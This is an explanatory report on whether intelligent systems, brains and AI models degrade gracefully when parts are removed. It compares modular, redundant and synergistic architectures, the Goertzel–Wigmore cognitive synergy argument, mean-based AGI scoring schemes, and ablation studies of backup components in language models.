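# Does general intelligence degrade gracefully? Synergistic, modular and redundant architectures

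## What it means to remove a part of an intelligent system

A person's mind depends on senses, regions of cortex and learned abilities such as language, and an AI model depends on groups of artificial neurons and abilities acquired in training. Injury and disease can remove these parts from people, and researchers remove them from models to find out what each one does. The system may then lose only the missing part's function, almost nothing, or far more than the part seemed to contribute. Engineers call degradation graceful when performance falls roughly in proportion to the damage, without a sudden collapse. Whether general intelligence degrades this way matters to neuropsychologists who study injured brains and to AI researchers who try to build a mind piece by piece.

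Reports from these two fields are hard to reconcile. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagined a human-level AI with ten critical components. It works with all ten, is dramatically impaired with eight, and may hardly do anything with six or seven. They based this on the cognitive synergy hypothesis, which holds that general intelligence depends on several processes helping one another, and suggested that two thirds of a human brain might be of little use either. They acknowledged that they had not proved any of this. Yet blind people reason well, and so do many people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, even though sight and language are large components by any count. Either the hypothesis is wrong about brains, or researchers in the two fields mean different things by a missing part.

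### Components and general intelligence

A component here is a part of a system, at any scale, that someone can name and remove, such as a sense, a brain region, a group of neurons or a trained ability. *From Defects to Failures* (Parhami, 1988) describes a view from reliability engineering in which a system is a set of components that are themselves systems, down to whatever level the engineer no longer cares about. The visual system, for example, is one component of a brain but also contains many smaller ones. An injury that destroys half of it removes several components at the smaller scale but no complete component at the larger one.

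An ability that can be named may not correspond to a part that can be removed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The list describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. Reasoning may therefore have no single location in a model, and switching off a group of neurons may slightly damage several faculties without destroying any. Burnell and colleagues also warn that the parts of a modern AI system may not be easy to separate.

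General intelligence here means competence across many kinds of task, including new ones. It differs from g, the statistical factor that reflects positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Psychologists compute g from differences among people, so it does not show how the parts of one person's mind depend on each other. Across a population, left leg length predicts right leg length very well, but losing one leg does not shorten the other. The correlations may also not hold for machines. In the discussion below the 2011 post, Goertzel pointed out that skill at verbal analogies correlates with many useful abilities in humans, while the AI programs of the time that solved such analogies could do nothing else useful.

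Breadth also comes in degrees, which makes the puzzle a little less difficult. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is a much weaker claim than saying the whole system would collapse. For example, a blind person cannot drive a car but may still be an excellent lawyer.

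### Where graceful degradation comes from

The idea came from computers that had to keep running. Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962), in *D825*, described a machine that Burroughs had designed for military command and control. They ruled out a single computer because the failure of its processor, memory or input-output control would disable the whole system. They also rejected a master computer directing several others, because its failure would bring down the rest. They chose sets of identical, freely connected modules, with as little as one extra module of each type, which could do useful work until another failed.

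The phrase "graceful degradation" was in use by 1965, when Burroughs (1965) listed it among the advantages of a later military computer, the D84. A year later, Williman, Koczela and Burnett put the phrase in quotation marks in a paper for NASA's *Spaceborne Multiprocessing Seminar* (1966). They were planning computers for a crewed Mars mission of about 420 days, far from any repair facility, and wanted a failure to remove only part of the computing capacity.

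This engineering usage sets a modest standard, since the dictionary entry *fail-soft* applies the term to any computer that keeps up a reduced level of service after a single fault. Requiring the loss to be roughly proportional to the damage is stricter, and whether a system meets that requirement depends partly on how its performance is measured. In Parhami's example, a car's brake fluid leaks through a broken joint, so the driver has to press harder and the car slows less. The brakes have degraded, but they have failed only when the car does not stop in time. The loss can be gradual if measured by deceleration, but it is all or nothing if measured by whether the car hits the wall. An intelligence test that gives no credit for half a solution can likewise make a gradual loss look all or nothing.

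Connectionists took up the term "graceful degradation" in the 1980s. They modelled the mind as a network of simple units and located its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between them. They held that such a network degrades gracefully by nature, without a spare module to take over. *The Appeal of PDP* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986) illustrates this with a tiny network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. Four input units hold the visual pattern, each at +1 or −1, and four output units produce the pattern for the smell. Every input unit connects to every output unit with a strength of +0.25 or −0.25, chosen so that each input pushes each output in the right direction. The four contributions of 0.25 add up to bring each output unit to its full strength of 1. Removing one input unit lowers the strength of every output to 0.75 but leaves its sign correct, and removing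 two lowers it to 0.5.

The network can store the sight and smell of a steak in the same connections as those of a rose if one adds the two sets of connection strengths together, provided that the two visual patterns are uncorrelated. With four input units, the patterns for rose and steak then agree on two units and differ on the other two. After the loss of any one input unit, all outputs keep the right sign. But if both of the units on which rose and steak differ are lost, the remaining input is identical for the two and the network gives the same answer to both, so losing the second unit does far more damage than losing the first. How gracefully a network degrades thus depends on how much it has to store and on which units are lost, even when its knowledge is spread over all the connections.

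McClelland and colleagues traced their approach back to neurologists and psychologists who had disagreed with strict localisation in the brain. Karl Lashley held that broad regions of cortex could stand in for one another, which they thought was an overstatement. The Russian neurologist Alexander Luria held that every mental process results from many roughly localised components working together. A small injury should cause little loss on Lashley's view but could cause a lot on Luria's.

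### Modular, redundant and synergistic

In a modular architecture, the parts do separate work, so removing one mainly eliminates that part's work. When the kettle in a kitchen breaks, the toaster still makes toast. In a redundant architecture, several parts can do the same work, so removing one has little effect. A cook with four rings on the stove can lose one and still make dinner. In a synergistic architecture, the parts depend on each other, so removing one also disables work done by the rest. If a bicycle loses its chain, the pedals can no longer drive the back wheel, even though both are undamaged.

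Computer engineers in the 1960s used "modular" differently from this report. Their modules were interchangeable units that could take over from one another. In this report's terms, the D825 was redundant because it had spare processors.

Real systems mix the three arrangements at different levels. One of the Mars computers in the NASA paper had two processors, three memory units and two input-output units, all connected. The processors were redundant with each other, since the machine could run on one at reduced speed. Processors and memory were synergistic, because the memory was useless without at least one working processor. The programs were largely modular, so an error in the program that compressed scientific data would not necessarily affect the steering.

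The same two parts can be redundant for one task and synergistic for another. A person who loses an eye can still read a newspaper as well as before, but completely loses the kind of depth perception that depends on comparing the two eyes' images. Calling a brain or a model "modular" is therefore not very informative unless we specify which parts and which tasks we mean.

### Four events under one name

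Researchers test for these arrangements mainly by removing parts of the system. In an AI model, this is called ablation. They switch off part of the model, or replace its activity with something uninformative such as its average value, and see what changes. They can choose the part exactly, repeat the test on an undamaged copy, and undo the change afterwards.

The counterpart in a brain is a lesion, an area of tissue damaged by a stroke, a tumour, an injury or surgery. In people, experimenters do not choose a lesion's borders, which seldom match those of a component.

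Ablations and lesions both damage a system that has already learned. People also call a part "missing" in three other situations, and vision is an example of how much the four situations can differ.

A blindfold cuts off a sighted adult's visual input and changes nothing else. She still knows what her kitchen looks like and can work out in her head whether a table would fit through the door. Asking an AI model a question about a picture without showing it the picture is the same sort of removal. Good performance without the input means that the task did not need fresh images. The system may still be using its machinery for vision and everything its other parts learned from that machinery.

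Suppose a stroke destroys the adult's visual cortex. She loses visual input, as she did under the blindfold, along with whatever else that tissue did. If she also used it to picture the table and the door, she may now fail at a problem she could solve blindfolded. A synergistic architecture should suffer most from damage after learning, because the remaining parts learned their functions while they could rely on the lost part.

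A person blind from birth is in a different position, because no part of their mind ever learned to rely on sight. They learned about distance by walking and reaching, and about much else from what people told them. A language model trained only on text is a rough parallel. Success in such a case shows that general intelligence can develop without vision, but not that vision contributes little to the thinking of a sighted person, whose mind developed with it.

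The remaining case is a design that its builders have not finished. For example, a robot's design might include a vision module that feeds a map, which in turn feeds a planner. If the map and planner are built before the vision module, they lack the input they were designed to use, and no learning has adapted them to work without it. Goertzel and Wigmore mainly had this case in mind, since they advised developers not to worry much if a half-built system fails to impress. A blind person's reasoning is poor evidence against them on this point, because a blind child's brain is a complete system that adapted to the lack of sight as it developed. Their remark about two thirds of a human brain, however, reads most naturally as a claim about damage, which studies of brain damage can test.

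Richard Loosemore, who replied to the post, suggested one reason why people might degrade gracefully while most half-built AI systems do not. He pictured a mapping from a system's mechanisms to its behaviour. A small change in mechanism makes only a small change in behaviour where the mapping is smooth, but can break the whole system where it is not. He conjectured that evolution had found, by trial and error, a relatively smooth region around the design of the human brain, and that an engineer who starts elsewhere does not have this advantage.

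*The Appeal of PDP* reports graceful degradation both when the input is poor and when the network is damaged. In the simplest networks, these two events can look the same. In the rose network, silencing an input gives exactly the same output as destroying its unit, because the unit has no other function. In a brain, or in a large model where the same neurons take part in many tasks, the two can have different effects.

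### The loss at once and the loss later

The apparent effect of losing a part also depends on when the system is checked. For the Mars computers, engineers allowed at most about five seconds to switch to a backup after a failure during critical manoeuvres such as entry into orbit. The machine might therefore seem useless two seconds after a fault but normal after ten.

Such recovery is called compensation. Other parts take over the function, the system relearns it, or outside aids supply it. An adult who loses her sight cannot read at first, but a year later, still blind, she may read braille and listen to her letters through a screen reader. The immediate loss shows how much she relied on sight, and the later loss shows how much she can do without it. The later loss can also be the larger one. Removing a part that mainly trains the others could have little effect on the system's performance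 at first but leave it unable to adapt as the world changes.

The measured loss depends on whether outside aids count as part of the system. A researcher who counts the screen reader will find a smaller loss than one who takes it away for the test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

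In a typical ablation experiment, the model cannot relearn because its connection strengths stay fixed during the test, whereas a person who has been blind for twenty years has had all that time to practice. Comparing their scores therefore means comparing an immediate loss with what remains after long compensation. The person could score higher even if both systems had depended on vision equally at the start.

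## How the parts combine decides what is lost

If a researcher removes the same two parts from two systems in the same way and tests both after the same delay, one may lose a fifth of its performance and the other nearly all of it, because the parts combine differently in each system. A small calculation shows how large the difference can be. It uses a system of ten components, each with a level between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully working), and a chosen rule that turns the ten levels into one figure for the performance of the whole.

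### Ten components under different rules

The simplest rule averages the ten levels. Each component then contributes up to a tenth of full performance, whatever happens to the others. If damage brings two components down to 0.1, performance is (8 + 0.2)/10, or 0.82. If both disappear, it is 0.80. Performance falls in proportion to the damage, as in a modular architecture whose parts each do an equal share of the work.

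Under a threshold rule, the system works fully while at least k of its ten components work, and stops when fewer do. If k is eight, the system still works fully after losing two components, but stops when it loses a third. A researcher who removed one component from the intact system would conclude that the system was redundant, while a researcher who removed one from the same system when only eight were left would conclude that it was synergistic.

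Mathematicians also have a whole family of rules called generalised means:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of components, x_i is the level of component i, and p is a number the user chooses. The rule raises each level to the power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this gives the arithmetic mean. With p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. A healthy component has a reciprocal of 1 and a component at 0.1 has a reciprocal of 10, so the two weak components contribute 20 to the sum and the eight healthy ones only 8. The average is 2.8, and its reciprocal gives a system level of 0.36. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten levels multiplied together, here 0.63. As p falls further below −1, the result approaches the level of the weakest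 component, 0.1.

The value of p expresses how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. If one component of a two-component system stays at 0.1, the other must reach 0.9 for the arithmetic mean to be 0.5. For the geometric mean to be 0.5, it must reach 2.5, or two and a half times full strength. The harmonic mean cannot reach 0.5, because it stays below 0.2 however strong the second component becomes. With large positive values of p, the result instead approaches the level of the strongest component, which suits a redundant system in which any one part can do the whole job.

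The rules diverge further when components disappear completely:

| Rule | Two of ten at 0.1 | Two removed | Three removed | Four removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Generalised mean with p = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Geometric mean (p near 0) | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
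| Threshold (eight must work) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The row for p = 0.2 can be read as describing a system whose tasks each take five steps, where each step needs one component drawn at random from the ten. With eight components left, each step succeeds with probability 0.8, so the system completes a fraction 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, of its tasks. The remaining components carry out their own steps as well as before, but their work is wasted whenever the task also needs a missing component. A tester would therefore find the system modular when scoring single steps but synergistic when scoring finished tasks.

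A system can also seem to degrade gracefully under partial damage but fail completely when one component is removed. Under the geometric mean, reducing one of ten components to half its level leaves the system at 0.93. Reducing it to a tenth leaves the system at 0.79, and reducing it to a hundredth leaves it at 0.63, but removing the component completely brings the system to 0.

These rules all treat the components as interchangeable, but in a real system the loss depends on which one is missing. Suppose a system's performance is the level of its memory multiplied by the average level of its nine other components. It loses all of its performance if its memory fails, but only a ninth if any other component does.

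### The ten-component argument

Goertzel and Wigmore arrived at their ten components while trying to explain why progress is so hard to measure. Researchers had several plausible tests for a finished human-level AI, such as earning a university degree on the same terms as a human student, but no accepted test for a system a quarter or half of the way there. Proposed tests of partial progress included making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. For each one, some researchers thought only a system well on its way to general intelligence could pass, while others expected a specialised program to pass by a shortcut.

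Goertzel and Wigmore call a property of a whole system "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of the system's construction. They suggest that general intelligence is tricky whenever computing power is limited, and offer cognitive synergy as one reason. They had in mind components such as separate memory systems, each with its own way of learning, as in OpenCog, an AI project they worked on. If such components depend on one another's help, a system with eight of ten components might do badly, and one with six or seven might do hardly anything.

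The number ten is only an illustration. They allow that another design might need seven components and fail badly with five, or that a system might have continuously varying quantities instead of separate components. Their description fits the row for p = 0.2 fairly well, where eight components give a third of full performance and seven or six give less than a fifth. But they gave no figures and did not say how a system with nine would perform. With p = 0.2, losing the first component reduces performance the most, from 1 to 0.59.

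If cognitive synergy were the only assumption, a good test could still detect partial progress. For example, if eight of the ten components gave a third of full performance, the test could measure that third. So Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger assumption, which they call tricky cognitive synergy: for any given task, some system is both much simpler than any six of the ten components and much better at the task than those six alone. They think this is plausible because a component that has to work with many others must be flexible enough to handle those interactions as well as its own problems. In their experience with OpenCog, preparing a process for tight integration took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.

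If one team spent ten years on six of the ten components and a rival team spent six months on a program that makes coffee, the rival's program would do better on the coffee test. A program built for any other single task would also beat the general system at that task, so the half-built system would look like a failure even if its builders' approach was right.

This conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it is of little use in deciding whether to keep funding the team, because a team on the wrong path would get the same poor results. Under these assumptions, poor results are not a reason to give up, but the argument gives no reason to continue either.

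In the discussion below the 2011 post, Goertzel did make a testable prediction. He imagined a test with a wide variety of tasks, unannounced so that nobody could prepare a program for them. He predicted that most general-purpose systems would do very poorly on it until they reached a critical level of completeness, after which their abilities would jump and then improve steadily. Recent language models show the steady progress more clearly than the jump. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-5 stood at 150.0 in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 that November, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. These scores don't refute Goertzel, since any jump may have come earlier. These models also acquire many of their abilities together in training, whereas he was thinking of a system that engineers assemble from parts.

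Elsewhere in the discussion, a reader proposed the Hutter Prize, a contest in text compression, as a measure of progress that nobody could game. Goertzel replied that small gains would probably come from minor improvements in statistical modelling, which would not lead to anything interesting. Compressing text well depends on predicting it well, and the most general AI systems of the 2020s grew out of models trained to predict text. Goertzel may still have been right about small gains in the contest, but a measure that looked narrow in 2011 turned out to be closely related to a route towards broad ability. This counts against the idea that every intermediate test must favour an approach that cannot lead to general intelligence.

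### From unfinished designs to damaged brains

Goertzel and Wigmore extended their argument from unfinished designs to the brain in half a sentence and cited no patients. Their remark about two thirds of a brain cannot hold for every way of losing a third, because some people live and reason with only one cerebral hemisphere.

Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, offered a more careful version in the comments. He recognized cognitive synergy from his work with brain-injured people. A rare symptom such as confabulation, in which a patient unknowingly produces false memories, might come from damage to one very small area. Poor working memory is much more common, and damage to any of several areas can cause it, because those areas have to work together. A planning test can therefore reliably show that a patient has trouble planning without showing which underlying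 process has failed.

This is one clinician's impression, but it suggests where a steep rule might apply in the brain. Working memory may be only as good as the weakest of the areas it depends on, yet the patient can still recognise faces and understand speech. A single brain can thus be synergistic within one ability and much more modular across abilities, so a patient who loses one ability may still be able to do much else.

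Richard Loosemore's idea about smoothness, that a small change in mechanism should make only a small change in behaviour, applies to both brains and programs. In the comments on the 2011 post, he argued that smoothness can fail inside components as well as between them. A team might want to make a poorly working system slightly better. If the better system needs a very different mechanism, adjusting the settings of the existing one will never produce it, and the programmers will be stuck without knowing why. He proposed staying as close as possible to the human design, where he expected fewer such problems. Goertzel agreed that such sensitivity was unavoidable but was more confident that careful analysis could find a design that worked.

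Even if Loosemore is right about the brain, smoothness protects only against small changes. Losing a few scattered neurons changes the mechanism only slightly, so a smooth design should survive it with little harm. Removing a whole component is a large change, and many small losses can add up to ruinous damage without any sudden drop. His conjecture could explain why people cope with slight damage, but it does not predict what happens to someone who loses all of their vision or language.

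### When one process gets stuck

Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to define precisely what it means for cognitive processes to help each other. He models a mind as several processes acting on a memory, which is a large network of nodes and links. One process might draw logical inferences, while another searches for good programs by imitating evolution. Each process uses patterns in the system's history to estimate which step would bring the system closer to its goals. A process is "stuck" when it finds no step that it can confidently predict will bring significant progress.

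Stuckness is a matter of degree. For each pattern that a process might produce, Goertzel multiplies four numbers: how strongly the pattern is associated with achieving the goals, the confidence in that estimate, the probability that the process will produce the pattern with the resources it has, and the confidence in that probability. The highest product is the process's confidence that it knows how to proceed, and its stuckness is 1 minus that product. For example, if the best available pattern has the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the product is about 0.25 and the stuckness is about 0.75.

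Goertzel defines two processes as having cognitive synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. He measures synergy as a weighted average of how often this happens at different degrees of stuckness. He also extends the definition to three processes, where it covers situations in which two of them are stuck. A system with only two of the three would then be stuck much more often than a system with all three. This is the closest the model comes to predicting the effect of removing a process.

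The formal model predicts a milder loss than Goertzel and Wigmore argued for in 2011. Suppose the definition is extended to ten processes, and in every situation exactly one of them can make progress, each equally often. The system is then as synergistic as this measure allows, but removing two processes leaves it stuck in only a fifth of situations, the same loss as under the arithmetic mean. The collapse that Goertzel and Wigmore described requires an assumption about tasks that the formal model does not include. For example, if a task leads through five such situations in a row and fails if the system gets stuck in any of them, the success rate falls to the 0.33 in the table.

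The measure also gives a high value to processes that never help each other. A chess program and a translation program would be an extreme case. Each fails on almost every problem the other can solve, but neither uses the other's work, so removing one doesn't make the other any worse. In the ordinary sense of the words, they are modular rather than synergistic.

Goertzel deals with help between processes separately, in conjectures about how much computing it takes for one process to translate the intermediate results of another. In his example, a system starts from the fact that Bob is nice and tries to conclude that Bob is helpful. It could use inference alone, or it could translate the problem into a form that evolutionary search can handle, search for the answer, and translate the answer back. If inference alone takes 20 units of computing, each translation takes 1, and the search takes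 3, the second method saves 15 units. He expects synergy where going through another process in this way often takes much less computing. The processes must be similar enough for translation to take little computing but different enough that they do not fail in the same situations.

This is a clearer account of helping than the 2011 post gave, and in principle researchers could check it by recording how often each process in a running system gets stuck. But the paper contains three conjectures and no theorems or measurements, and Goertzel calls his application of the model to his own AI design "hand-wavy". His examples from that design even suggest some redundancy. Three of its processes can each extend a pattern in memory by a different method, so when one gets stuck, another can try. If the methods often succeed on the same patterns, removing one may do little damage.

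### The same dispute in scoring AGI

The choice of rule became a practical matter when researchers began to give AI systems a single score for general intelligence. In the debate over the 2011 post, Russell Wallace had proposed testing general intelligence with a combination of many tasks. Goertzel answered that the tasks could be weighted in many ways, and that the weights would determine which systems scored highest. Fourteen years later, two papers disagreed on almost the same point.

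Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from the correlations among many mental tests. Each of ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, and the score is the sum. They applied the scheme to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

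| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as the plot of a story a user told the model yesterday. Both models scored zero on it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this result to amnesia. They say developers work around it by giving a model very long texts to hold in its working memory, and warn that such "capability contortions" create a brittle illusion of general ability.

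A summed score is easy to read as a distance travelled. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) presented the framework as a sign that AI was already halfway to AGI and expected ordinary research and engineering to cover most of the rest. Khoja, who had also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028. The essay later appeared with a note in which he said that new models had made him more confident. His choice of 95 avoids much of the trouble with sums, because a system with no long-term memory storage can reach at most 90, and a score of 95 guarantees at least half marks in every ability. The sum and the geometric mean nearly agree near the top of the scale but can be far apart halfway up.

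Hendrycks and colleagues were aware of the problem. They compare a mind to an engine that its weakest components ultimately limit, which supports a combining rule close to the minimum, although they chose a sum. They point out that a system with a total of 90 points but no long-term memory storage would be severely limited. They also describe their equal weights as one of many possible configurations and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

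Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected to the sum because it lets excellence in some abilities hide a complete failure in others. Fourati calls this property compensability, which is unrelated to recovery after a loss. Fourati proposed instead taking the generalised mean of the ten scores for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averaging the results. As p falls, the score drops for a system with uneven abilities but stays much the same for one with even abilities.

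Using the scores from the definition paper, Fourati found that GPT-4 fell from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (The 58 is one point above the total in the table.) GPT-5 had an arithmetic mean of 58, a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. Fourati also considered a hypothetical successor that scored 30% in long-term memory storage and was otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55, nearly half of the distance from GPT-5's score to 100.

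The new measure involves arbitrary choices of its own. GPT-5's geometric mean is strictly 0, because one of the ten scores multiplied together is 0. It is reported as 16 only because Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth. Had he used a number a thousand times smaller, it would have been about 8. The range of p also matters. GPT-5's score is close to zero for most negative values of p, so averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would roughly double the 24.

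The result also depends on how one divides the abilities. GPT-5's 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning come from full marks in deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, half marks in induction, and zero in adapting to an unstated rule. When Fourati recalculated this score as an unweighted geometric mean of the five subskills, it fell from 70% to 5%. Applying the strict rule to finer divisions will therefore produce more failures, because at least one piece is more likely to score zero.

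In the same paper, Fourati also applied the method to seventeen benchmarks and gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 67, which is not comparable with GPT-5's 24 because the tests are different. GPT-5.1 scored 1% on one of the seventeen, a set of very difficult mathematics contest problems, although it scored 94% on another mathematics contest. GPT-5.1's harmonic mean is about 11 over all seventeen benchmarks and about 28 without the very difficult contest. A low score on such a test may mean only that the problems are hard for everyone, but it lowers the harmonic mean in the same way as a missing faculty would.

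Fourati also defended the measure by comparing it with harder tests. GPT-5's score of 24 was closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But in April 2026 Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.5 at 85% on the same puzzles. To stay close to that result, the measure would have to give GPT-5.5 a similar score, which would require large gains in every weak ability, including memory. Nobody appears to have calculated that score. An August 2026 copy of the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave 27 for GPT-4 and 57 for GPT-5, and no later scores on the ten abilities have come to light, so both papers' figures are best read as describing older models.

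### Why a score is no evidence of architecture

Hendrycks and Fourati disagree about how much a weakness should count, not about what the models did, since they worked from essentially the same ten results. The answer depends on the purpose. An employer who wants help with separate jobs, such as translating letters and checking sums, could reasonably use an average. But if one system has to run a project for six months, the employer should look at its weakest relevant ability, because forgetting Monday's decisions by Tuesday would ruin the project.

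Neither score measures what would happen to the other nine abilities if one disappeared. Ten unconnected programs, each with full marks in a different ability, would together score 100 under every generalised mean. So would a single system with full marks in all ten abilities, even if those abilities depended completely on one another. If the visual part of each were removed, the set of programs would keep nine perfect abilities, while the single system might keep none. No way of combining the original scores could have revealed this difference, because both had full marks in every ability.

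Fourati gives two arguments that human abilities reinforce each other. The first is that people who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, but this correlation does not show that one ability needs another, just as the correlation between the lengths of people's left and right legs does not show that one leg needs the other to grow. The second argument is better because it is about how one ability affects another within a mind: limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back a person's reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues give similar examples from their own tests, where following a film takes vision, hearing and working memory together, and advanced mathematics takes both reasoning and mathematical knowledge. A system that lost its hearing would then lose points for films too, even with its vision intact, but could still do algebra.

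The scores at least rule out the most extreme form of the ten-component claim for these ten abilities. GPT-4 scored zero in four of them but got full marks for writing and for knowledge of science. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no long-term memory storage. Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that their components are parts of a mechanism, whereas these abilities are things a system can do, and one mechanism may produce several of them. They could also point out that neither model had ever had a durable memory, so neither had learned to rely on one. A fairer test of dependence would be to disable the machinery behind one ability in a system that has all ten, then measure the other nine again.

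## Backup and self-repair: why removing one part can show nothing

Disabling one part of a system shows how much the system depended on that part only if no other part takes over its function. If another part does take over, performance may barely drop, and the disabled part will look useless. Researchers can detect this by removing two parts, first one at a time and then together.

### The pairwise removal test

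Suppose a system takes a test, and loss(A) is the number of points it loses when someone removes part A. The pairwise test computes

loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

Three invented cases give three different results:

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Backups | 0 | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Mutual dependence | 20 | 20 | 20 | −20 |

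In a modular architecture, A and B each contribute 10 points independently, so the losses from removing them add up. In a redundant architecture, each part can back up the other, so the score doesn't drop until both are gone. In a synergistic architecture, A and B depend on each other and contribute 20 points only when both are present. Removing A loses all 20, and removing B as well causes no further loss.

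Single removals undervalue backups and overvalue dependent parts. Adding up the losses from removing each part alone gives 0 points for the two backups and 40 for the two dependent parts, although each pair is worth 20. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfect backup can be indistinguishable from a useless part under any method that examines the parts of an undamaged system one by one.

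A negative result can also come from the test itself. A system that answers 40% of four-choice questions correctly cannot fall much below 25%, the score for guessing. If A and B do separate work worth 10 points each, removing both lowers the score by only 15 points instead of 20, so the result is −5 even though neither part depends on the other.

Researchers also disagree about what to call a negative result. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes removing pairs of related features from an AI model of cell biology. The joint effect was typically about 74% of the sum of the two single effects, which the paper calls redundancy. It measured changes in the model's later activity, where two features can overlap by disturbing the same things. If it had measured lost performance, the same figures would have suggested dependence.

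### Too many combinations to test

A part may have more than one backup. In the ten-component system that works as long as eight components do, removing any two components has no effect, and the system fails only when a third is removed. Testing every larger group soon becomes impossible. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, which are units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. These heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and the number of possible groups of any size has 44 digits.

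Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting with a group of parts whose job they already know. They remove each of the other parts once with the group in place and once without it, and look for parts whose removal matters more when the group is missing. This is essentially the pairwise test with a whole group in place of A.

One experiment used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help copy the right name into the answer. In the intact model, the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three name movers reduces this margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads at once does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

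To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their ordinary output. The margin then fell by a further 0.57. Their method was less precise in twelve further tests. Its rankings agreed with the measured repair in eleven of them, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

Backup can also vary between copies of the same design. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports on ten training runs of a model that learned to sort. Removing a single component from one group lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8. In one run, single removals slightly improved accuracy, but removing the group took it from 73% to zero. In another run, single removals lowered accuracy by 9 points and removing the group lowered it by 14, so that model had much less backup.

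A large loss after one removal can also mislead. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes models that label each item in a sequence, using a normalisation step that lets information pass between distant items. Removing a component also cut this shared path, so the loss attributed to the component included the loss from cutting the path. Retraining the model without the component gave a result that differed from the ablation result by roughly a factor of ten. The retrained model is comparable to a person who never had the part, and the ablated model to one who has just lost it.

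### Identical copies and different parts

Two parts can back each other up without being alike. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* uses "redundancy" for structurally identical components that serve the same function, and "degeneracy" for structurally different components that can serve the same or similar functions. A spare tyre is redundant in this narrow sense, while a bicycle is degenerate with a car because either can get its owner to work. The redundant architecture defined earlier in this report includes both.

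According to *Multistability and metastability*, the examples of degeneracy that the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected in 2001 ranged from the genetic code to the many ways people can communicate the same message. *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* gives the example of cells, which can produce ATP, their energy supply, by glycolysis or by oxidative phosphorylation. The two routes differ in efficiency, by-products and weaknesses. A lack of oxygen stops oxidative phosphorylation but not glycolysis, whereas two identical copies of one route would both fail for the same reason.

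Edelman had already worked with Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns on a measure of degeneracy. It is low when every part affects the output separately or when all parts affect it in the same way. It is high when different parts can produce similar effects but also act independently. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* notes that this mathematical treatment is closely related to a measure of biological complexity.

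Degenerate parts often also do other jobs. The bicycle can replace the car for commuting but not for moving house, so a pairwise test would show backup on the first task and none on the second.

### The Hydra effect

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of attention heads, and an MLP, which works on each position in the text separately. Both add their output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score every possible next word.

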